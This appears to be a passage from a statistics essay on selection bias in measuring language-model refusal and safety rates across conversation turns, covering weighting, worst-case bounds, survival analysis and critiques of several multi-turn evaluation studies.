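In conversations that ended at turn 5, the recorded refusal rate is about 33% for the first four turns and 70% at the fifth. The model was no more likely to refuse at turn 5 than before. The rate is higher because refusals drove users away, so selecting conversations that ended at turn 5 also selects for refusals at that turn. A researcher who missed this could conclude that the model suddenly became stricter.

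The size of the distortion follows from the departure rates. As before, p is the chance of a refusal, and r and a are the shares of users who leave after a refusal and after an answer. At every turn before the last, the user stayed, so the observed refusal rate is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

At the last turn the user left, so the rate is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)a].

For the group with a 20% chance of refusal, these formulas give 12% at the earlier turns and 56% at the last turn. If r equals a, both formulas reduce to p and the distortion disappears.

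A conversation's final length depends partly on the replies that the researcher wants to study. Kireyev's estimates from real use show that a first refusal made users of several models less likely to send another message. Matching conversations on final length therefore selects replies partly by the reactions they caused. Researchers can match well on factors settled before the model replies, such as the opening request or the type of user.

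A turn limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the product in the example stops every conversation at turn 5. The 283 conversations that reach the limit all end for the same external reason, but conversations reach it only if their users stay through the first four turns. The refusal rate in those 283 would be about 24% at turns 1 to 4 and 32% at turn 5.

### Where grouping revealed a real trend

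Researchers who study online behavior have nevertheless had good reasons to group by length. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, analyzed about 40 million comments from April 2015. They divided each user's comments into sessions, starting a new session after any break of more than an hour. They measured a comment's quality by its length, reading level, votes and number of replies.

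Within sessions of equal length, all four measures declined from the first comment to the last. In sessions of ten comments, each comment scored on average 0.3 points lower than the one before. Longer sessions also began with better comments. A plot of all sessions together would therefore hide some of the decline, because the weaker short sessions would drop out at later positions.

This effect reversed the trend on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) reports that answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best answer, but were less likely to be accepted when sessions of equal length were compared. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes the same reversal on Facebook, where people seemed to spend more time on each item as a session went on, but spent less and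 less within sessions of equal length. People who view items slowly tend to have longer sessions, so they make up more of the data at late positions.

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Alipourfard and colleagues prove that it requires two conditions. For these sessions, the mix of session lengths must change with position, and the outcome must differ between lengths. The first condition always holds in a chat log where conversations end at different turns, because only conversations of at least t turns contribute to turn t. A reader therefore only needs to check whether long and short conversations have different refusal rates at the same turn.

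The paradox alone doesn't show which trend is correct. In the two-group example, the usual plot falls and the grouped plot rises, and both are wrong. Grouping is more credible for the websites because session length there probably depends more on the person than on how the latest comment or answer turned out. Singer and colleagues consider two explanations for why long sessions open with better comments. Users who plan to write more may put more effort into their first comment, or a well-received first comment may encourage them to continue. They favor the first explanation because a comment's length and reading level don't depend on other people's reactions, and replies tend to arrive slowly. A chat user, by contrast, usually reads the model's reply before deciding whether to write again.

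Singer and colleagues found that the Reddit curves fall throughout the session, which also supports a real decline. If users simply stopped after a weak comment, at a rate that didn't change during the session, the curves would stay flat until a drop at the last comment.

### Checking whether the last turn creates the trend

Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, found a clear last-turn effect in an online game with more than 850,000 players. They grouped sessions by the number of games played and by the players' initial skill. Scores rose gradually with practice, but the last game's score was abnormally high. Players were more likely to stop after a large improvement, so they probably ended the session because of the high score.

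This effect can distort other findings. Stafford and Dewar, who first analyzed the data, found in 2014 that players who spread their first ten games over more than a day scored higher than those who played them within a day. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this was partly because players who took breaks had more games among their ten that were the last of a session.

Several of these researchers checked their results with a shuffle test, which randomizes the order of items within each session to see whether the trend disappears. Lerman recommends such tests for detecting Simpson's paradox, and shuffling removed most of the Reddit decline, as expected if order matters. But shuffling also removes a trend that comes only from the last turn. In the two-group example, shuffling the conversations that ended at turn 5 gives a refusal rate of about 41% at every position. A researcher might take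 the difference from the original 33% and 70% as evidence that the model changed. The test confirms that order matters, but it can't distinguish a change in the model from a user's decision to leave.

A more useful check compares replies at the same turn. At turn 5 in the example, the model refused in 70% of the conversations that ended there and in 21% of those that continued. A gap this large means that grouping by final length will give misleading results. If the gap is small at every turn, that suggests the latest reply had little to do with whether the conversation ended, so grouping is safer.

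Leaving out the last turn partly corrects the bias. It gives a flat line at 33% for the conversations that ended at turn 5, which is the correct trend at the wrong level. The trend is correct only if users react to refusals in the same way throughout. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of refusing at every turn of every conversation, and 10% of users leave after an answer. If the share who leave after a refusal rises from 10% at turn 1 to 90% at turn 4, the refusal rate in conversations that reached turn 5 falls from 50% at turn 1 to 10% at turn 4. This looks like a severe loss of safety, but it comes entirely from users becoming more likely to leave after a refusal.

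Grouping conversations by length is most reliable when the length is fixed before the conversation begins, so the replies can't affect it. For example, participants in a paid study might have to send exactly eight messages, or a program might draw the number of turns at random. In ordinary chat logs, the researcher rarely knows how long the user intended to stay.

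## Correct for early endings in usage logs

Some statistical methods can estimate E[Y_t], the refusal rate if every conversation had continued, or put bounds on how far it can be from the plotted rate. Statisticians developed most of them for medical studies, where patients drop out or die before the last visit.

The researcher should first tabulate how many conversations remain at each turn, split by whether the latest reply was a refusal. The researcher then fits a model that predicts which users leave and uses its predictions to weight the remaining conversations. Because that model can be wrong, the researcher should next run a sensitivity analysis, and finally compute worst-case bounds, which hold whatever the users' reasons for leaving.

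### Weighting the conversations that remain

Inverse probability weighting gives each remaining conversation more weight the less likely it was to remain. According to course notes by Davidian (2017), Horvitz and Thompson proposed the idea for surveys in 1952, and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed a general theory of it for missing data in 1994.

In the earlier example, the model refuses 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. Half of the users leave after a refusal, and 10% leave after an answer. At turn 1 the model refuses in 500 conversations and answers in 500. Of the 500 it refused, 250 continue to turn 2, and it refuses again in 170 of them. Of the 500 it answered, 450 continue, and it refuses in 144 of them. The plot therefore shows 314 refusals in 700 conversations at turn 2, or 45%, when the true rate is 50%.

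A refused conversation had a 50% chance of remaining, so it counts 1/0.5 = 2 times. An answered one had a 90% chance, so it counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. The weighted refusal rate is

(170 × 2 + 144 × 1.11) / (250 × 2 + 450 × 1.11) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%.

The researcher doesn't need to know which group a conversation belongs to. Which users left after a refusal was purely random, so the 250 who stayed are an unbiased sample of all 500.

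At later turns the chances multiply. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the procedure for clinical trials. One logistic regression covers all visits and predicts p_k, the chance that someone who is still present leaves at visit k. For a chat log, the weight at turn t is

W_t = 1 / [(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(t−1))].

Useful predictors of leaving include the label of the latest reply, the number of earlier refusals, the subject and risk score of the request, and the turn number. Unlike Kireyev's study of why users leave, weighting doesn't need to establish whether a refusal caused the departure. It only needs recorded data that predict leaving well.

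Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Turn | Still going | Plotted refusal rate | Largest possible weight | Equivalent number of conversations | Worst-case bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
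| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 700 | 45% | 2 | 643 | 31% to 61% |
| 3 | 504 | 40% | 4 | 401 | 20% to 70% |
| 5 | 283 | 32% | 16 | 145 | 9% to 81% |
| 10 | 88 | 23% | 512 | 9 | 2% to 93% |

The weighted estimate is still useful at turn 5, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but it is close to worthless by turn 10. If every conversation had continued, about 67 would have opened with nine refusals in a row, but each of those had a 1 in 512 chance of reaching turn 10. The log probably contains none of them, so the estimate will usually be too low. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

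Weighting can't help when a rule, such as a turn limit, ends every conversation of some kind, because those conversations have no chance of continuing.

### When the reason for leaving is not in the log

Suppose the users in the 80% group want something dangerous, and 42% of those remaining leave after each turn, whatever the model replies. In the other group, 18% of those remaining leave after each turn. As before, 290 users from the first group and 410 from the second reach turn 2, and the plot shows 45%. This time the log doesn't record why users left.

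A researcher who uses the replies to model which users leave would find that 63% of refused users and 77% of answered users stayed, giving weights of 1.59 and 1.30. The weighted refusal rate is 47%. Dangerous requests are refused more often, so the replies are partial evidence of intent, and weighting removes about a third of the error. The remaining error cannot be detected from the log.

*Semiparametric regression for repeated outcomes with nonignorable nonresponse* (Rotnitzky, Robins and Scharfstein, 1998) deals with data that are missing for reasons the record doesn't capture. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* adds one term, γ × Y_t, to the log-odds that a person remains, where Y_t is the outcome that would go missing. In a chat log where Y_t marks a refusal, among conversations with the same record so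 far, the odds of a refusal in those that ended are e^(−γ) times the odds in those that continued. If γ is zero, ordinary weighting is correct.

The data contain no information about γ, so the researcher tries a range of values. In the original example, the estimate at turn 2 is 45% if the ended conversations had half the odds of a refusal, 50% if they had the same odds, and 54% if they had double. In the version with hidden intent, doubling the odds raises the estimate from 47% to 51%. The true factor in that version is between 1.6 and 1.8, so the correct answer lies between those two estimates. The factor is unknown in a real log, but a researcher can get a sense of scale by removing a strong predictor, such as the risk score, from the model of leaving and seeing how far the estimate moves.

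Worst-case bounds need no model of leaving. The calculation is the same as for missing replies in a fixed panel, with all the ended conversations counted first as answers and then as refusals:

P(S_t = 1) × E[Y_t | S_t = 1] ≤ E[Y_t] ≤ P(S_t = 1) × E[Y_t | S_t = 1] + P(S_t = 0).

The gap between the bounds equals the share of conversations that have ended. At turn 2 in the example, the true refusal rate is at least 31%, based on the 314 observed refusals, and at most 61%, if all 300 missing replies would have been refusals. The rate may therefore have fallen by as much as 19 points since turn 1 or risen by as much as 11. By turn 5, the bounds are 9% and 81%.

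A modest assumption can narrow these bounds. If users mostly leave after refusals, the ended conversations would probably have had at least as high a refusal rate as the remaining ones. The plotted rate then becomes the lower bound, which gives 45% to 61% at turn 2 and 32% to 81% at turn 5. These ranges are still too wide to establish whether the refusal rate fell, but a researcher could reject a claim that it fell by 30 points.

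### What fixed effects remove

Many analyses of repeated measurements use fixed effects, which give each conversation its own baseline and estimate only the change within conversations. With two turns, this means subtracting each conversation's first score from its second, so conversations that ended after turn 1 contribute nothing to the estimate.

Fixed effects remove everything that stays constant within a conversation, including user intent that the log doesn't record. They don't remove the effect of users reacting to replies, because a conversation is more likely to reach turn 2 if the model answered at turn 1. Fixed effects and weighting therefore fail in opposite situations. The model doesn't change between turns in either row of this table, so the correct estimate of the change is zero.

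| Why users leave | Plotted change, turn 1 to turn 2 | After weighting on replies | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| They react to the latest reply | −5 points | 0 | +9 points |
| Their intent, which the log doesn't record | −5 points | −3 points | 0 |

If both methods give the same estimate of the change, neither of these causes of selection is likely to explain it. If the estimates differ, the direction of the difference may help show why users left.

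Fixed effects also don't adjust for anything else that changes during a conversation, such as requests becoming more serious or the text getting longer. And they can't compare the overall safety of two models when each conversation uses only one, because the model is then part of each conversation's baseline.

### Comparing two models that keep different users

Suppose a company assigns users at random to model A or model B and compares the safety of replies at turn 10. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at turn 1. By turn 10 the groups may differ, because one model may have kept users the other would have lost.

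Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes the medical version of this problem with an invented drug trial. The drug raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points in patients who would live with or without it. But the treated survivors average 700 points and the untreated survivors 750, because the drug also keeps alive some patients whose scores are low. Rubin's solution is to measure the drug's average effect only in patients who would live with or without it. This is called the survivor average causal effect.

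For the two chat models, the users might divide like this:

| Users | Share | Safe replies at turn 10 with A | Safe replies at turn 10 with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay with either model | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Would stay only with A | 30% | 60% | none to score |
| Would leave both | 40% | none to score | none to score |

Model A is 10 points safer for the users who would stay with either model. But the company's data would show 75% safe replies for A and 80% for B, because half of A's remaining users are people with riskier conversations who would have left if they had used B. Each figure is correct for that model's remaining users, but comparing them doesn't show which model is safer.

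In real data, nobody knows who would have stayed with the other model. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that the treatment never shortens anyone's life, so every survivor in the untreated group would also have survived with treatment. The equivalent assumption here is that everyone who stays with B would also have stayed with A. Then the users who stay with B are the ones who would stay with either model, and their rate of safe replies with B is 80%. These users make up half of those who stay with A, so their rate with A is between 50% and 100%. For them, the effect of using A instead of B is between −30 and +20 percentage points.

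We can't tell from that range which model is safer, and the assumption behind it is doubtful for chat models because some users may prefer B. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* notes that methods for estimating this effect rely on untestable assumptions and should be used with sensitivity analyses.

Counting every ended conversation as safe would fill in the missing scores, but it would make a model look safer for driving people away. Rubin similarly objects to giving dead patients a quality-of-life score of zero, because that mixes a value judgment with the facts.

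### Hazards and censoring

Survival analysis asks how long a conversation lasts before its first failure. If h_t is the hazard (the chance of a first failure) at turn t, the share of conversations with no failure through turn t is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t).

Statisticians call a conversation censored if it ends before any failure. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, counts a censored conversation among those at risk until it ends, then drops it from the calculation. The method is accurate if, at each later turn, the censored conversations would have failed at the same rate as those that continued.

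The hazard of compliance can fall over a conversation even if the model hasn't become more resistant. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, point out that the highest-risk members of a population tend to die or exit first, so the pattern for the whole population can differ from the pattern for any individual. If testers run the two-group example and end each conversation when the model first complies, the hazard falls from 50% at turn 1 to 32% at turn 2 and 24% at turn 3. Each conversation's chance of compliance stays the same from turn to turn, but the hazard falls because conversations with a higher chance tend to end sooner.

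A rising hazard is more informative. If each conversation had a constant risk and no other departures changed the mix of conversations, losing the riskiest ones could only lower the average risk. In *TAF-MED*, no conversation ended early and the hazard of an unsafe reply roughly doubled from turn 1 to turn 2, so early failures of the riskiest cases cannot explain the rise.

Departures can distort the plotted refusal rate without changing the hazard. When half of the users leave after a refusal, as in the two-group example, both groups lose half of their conversations that have had no answer so far. The hazards are still 50%, 32% and 24%, and the formula gives a correct cumulative failure of 74% by turn 3. Counting the departed conversations as safe would give 60%. The correct result depends on both groups giving up at the same rate. If users with the hardest requests gave up sooner, the estimate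 would be too high, and the researcher would have to weight the remaining conversations here as well.

Comparing the hazards of two models reintroduces the selection problem. In the table, model B is the one from the example, and model A is half as likely as model B to comply with any given request at any turn.

| Turn | Hazard with A | Hazard with B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
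| 2 | 22% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 19% | 24% | 1.2 |

By turn 3, B has failed on most of the easy requests, so the comparison is between hard requests for B and a more mixed set for A. This makes B appear to catch up with A. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, trace this warning to a 2010 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* explains Hernán's further point that the ratio may eventually fall below 1, making a harmful treatment appear beneficial. Statisticians still disagree about how serious the problem is. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, cite several who defend the hazard ratio as a valid summary.

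### Does gradual drift protect a model?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models. The models answered exam-style questions, then received up to eight follow-up messages pressing them to change their answers. Failure meant the first wrong answer, so the study measures consistency under pressure rather than safety. The analysis included only conversations with a correct first answer, so some early failures may come from regression to the mean.

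Li and colleagues' main finding concerns how far the user's messages moved from one subject to another. They used embeddings to measure the shift between consecutive messages, and kept a running total of these shifts as cumulative drift. They then fitted a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature. The hazard ratio for the latest shift was between about 1.2 and 4.6, depending on the model, and the ratio for cumulative drift was between about 0.2 and 0.8. They conclude that abrupt shifts are "catastrophic" and that gradual drift is "highly protective".

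Drift accumulates only while a conversation survives, which could produce the protective result in two ways. The simpler one occurs if an analysis uses a single drift total for each conversation. Suppose every conversation has a 30% chance of failing in each round, whatever the user writes, and every round after the first adds 0.5 to the total. A conversation that fails in round 2 ends with a total of 0.5, and one that lasts eight rounds ends with 3.5. A regression would show an association between higher total drift and longer survival, even though drift has no effect on survival.

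The Cox formulas avoid this error because they use the total up to the current round and compare only conversations that are still going. But Li and colleagues base their main quantitative conclusions on accelerated failure time models, which predict how long a conversation lasts from one set of values per conversation. Li and colleagues don't state whether the drift totals among those values stop at the failure. One of these models had a prediction error of 0.000 at round 8, compared with 0.265 at round 4. The 0.000 could result from totals that reveal how long a conversation lasted, or from coding every conversation as finished by round 8.

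The other route affects even a correctly built Cox model. Suppose half of the conversations are robust and half are fragile. Robust ones fail 10% of the time after a small shift and 20% after a large one, while fragile ones fail 40% and 80% of the time. After a round with a small shift, 60% of the surviving conversations are robust. After a large shift, 80% are. If all the survivors then get a small shift, the hazard is 22% for those that had a small shift before and 16% for those that had a large one. The hazard ratio of 0.73 makes the earlier large shift look protective, although it only left a smaller share of fragile conversations among the survivors. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes the general rule that an exposure and an unrelated risk factor become dependent among survivors.

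Li and colleagues' baseline Cox model includes a term for each conversation's unmeasured fragility, a standard remedy for this kind of selection. The protective ratios come from their second Cox model, which adjusts for language model, subject and difficulty but has no such term in its formula. Selection could therefore explain at least the weaker ratios. Conversations would have to differ much more than in the example to produce a ratio of 0.2.

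Li and colleagues also report a result in the opposite direction. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. An adjusted ratio and a raw comparison can differ in direction because conversations with large total drift also contain large shifts, but Li and colleagues do not discuss the contradiction. They also infer that the risk of failure accelerates, because a test showed that the effect of the latest shift changes over time. But that test is about the hazard ratio, which can change through selection alone, as it did for models A and B.

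The evidence so far doesn't show that gradual drift protects a model. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning small or large early shifts, continuing every conversation through all eight rounds even after a wrong answer, and comparing error rates in the last round.

### Two ways to reduce the problem

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) accounted for differences between requests by stratifying. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans, of up to ten turns each, on 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks, and stopped at the first success. The paper's Cox model gives each harmful intent its own baseline hazard, so it compares attacks in different languages only within the same intent. In the example with models A and B, separate baselines for the two groups would recover the correct ratio of 2 at every turn. Differences within an intent can still cause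 some selection, for instance if a more detailed version of a task succeeds sooner.

In five of the 18 comparisons with English, the 95% confidence interval excluded a ratio of 1. Chance alone would produce about one such result. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu. Talokar and colleagues attribute the Qwen result mainly to poor tool use in those languages, so it probably reflects a loss of ability more than better safety.

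They count time in plans tried, not in turns. Their hazard therefore measures how much an attacker gains from trying another plan, not whether a model becomes less safe as a single conversation goes on.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses restricted mean survival time, which avoids comparing only the runs that survive. In 84,540 runs with eight models, an agent chose at each of 20 steps whether to take a small reward and stop or wait for a larger one. The task tests whether agents keep to a plan, not whether they refuse requests. The restricted mean survival time is the average number of steps before an agent takes the small reward, counted up to the 20-step limit. Every run that started contributes to this average, so it can be compared fairly between two randomly assigned conditions.

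The reported average was 16.47 steps, but about 82% of the runs never took the reward, so an average over 20 steps could not be lower than 16.49. The figure seems to cover 19 intervals instead. This makes little difference to comparisons within the study but would affect comparisons with other studies.

About 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step, and the risk of taking it was low afterward. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as an early impulse, but the pooled curve combines eight models and 64 conditions with very different risks. At any given step, agents told to act as a child had more than eight times the odds of taking the reward as agents told to act as an adult. Agents in the most impulsive combinations of model and condition would leave first, so the pooled risk could fall even if the risk within each combination were constant. For two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral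 Small, the risk also became high again near the end, which this kind of selection can't produce.

Talokar and colleagues report a similar average, which adds up the share of tasks on which the model has failed within one plan, two plans and so on up to ten. A model that fails on 60% of tasks at the first plan and never fails on the rest scores 6.0, while one that fails on the same 60% only at the tenth plan scores 0.6. For a laboratory test, this kind of average is easier to interpret than a hazard ratio, but for usage logs it requires the same assumption as the Kaplan–Meier method about users who left.

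### Continuing the conversation after the user has left

Statisticians developed these corrections because they couldn't observe the missing outcomes. *The estimands framework*, a guide for clinical trials, says that researchers usually can't define what would have happened if a patient had not died, since they can't specify how the patient would have avoided death. But a company that kept a chat's text, system prompt and model can continue the conversation from the point where the user left.

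To continue a conversation that ended early, a person or another model has to write the user's next message, and their instructions determine what the result measures. Repeating the refused request tests how the model responds to persistence, while changing the subject tests how it treats a new request after a refusal. Nobody knows what the real users would have done, so the researcher should report results for several sets of instructions.

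The final estimate combines the recorded replies with the new ones:

P(S_t = 1) × (recorded refusal rate) + P(S_t = 0) × (refusal rate in the continued conversations).

At turn 2 in the original example, the model would have refused in 62% of the 300 ended conversations, which gives an overall refusal rate of (314 + 186) / 1,000 = 50%. If the invented user made milder requests and the model refused only 40% of them, the estimate would be 43%. Each 10-point error in the refusal rate for the invented continuations moves the estimate by 3 points at turn 2 and by 7 at turn 5, where 72% of conversations have ended. Errors also build up, because at turn 5 some conversations would contain four invented messages in a row.

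Continuing a random sample of the conversations that ended early is enough. With a sample of 300, the estimated refusal rate for those conversations has a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. If 30% of all conversations ended early, that corresponds to about 2 points in the overall refusal rate.

The researcher can test the invented user on conversations that did continue, by cutting each one off at turn t, having the invented user write the next message, and comparing the model's refusal rate with the recorded rate at turn t + 1. People who stayed may differ from those who left, so each conversation should be weighted by p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of leaving. This gives more weight to conversations that resemble the ended ones. Passing the test doesn't prove that the invented user matches the people who left, because those people may still differ from the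 ones who stayed in ways the log doesn't record. But unlike the weighting and bounding methods, the invented-user method scores replies that the model wrote, and anyone can read the invented messages and judge whether a real user might have sent them.
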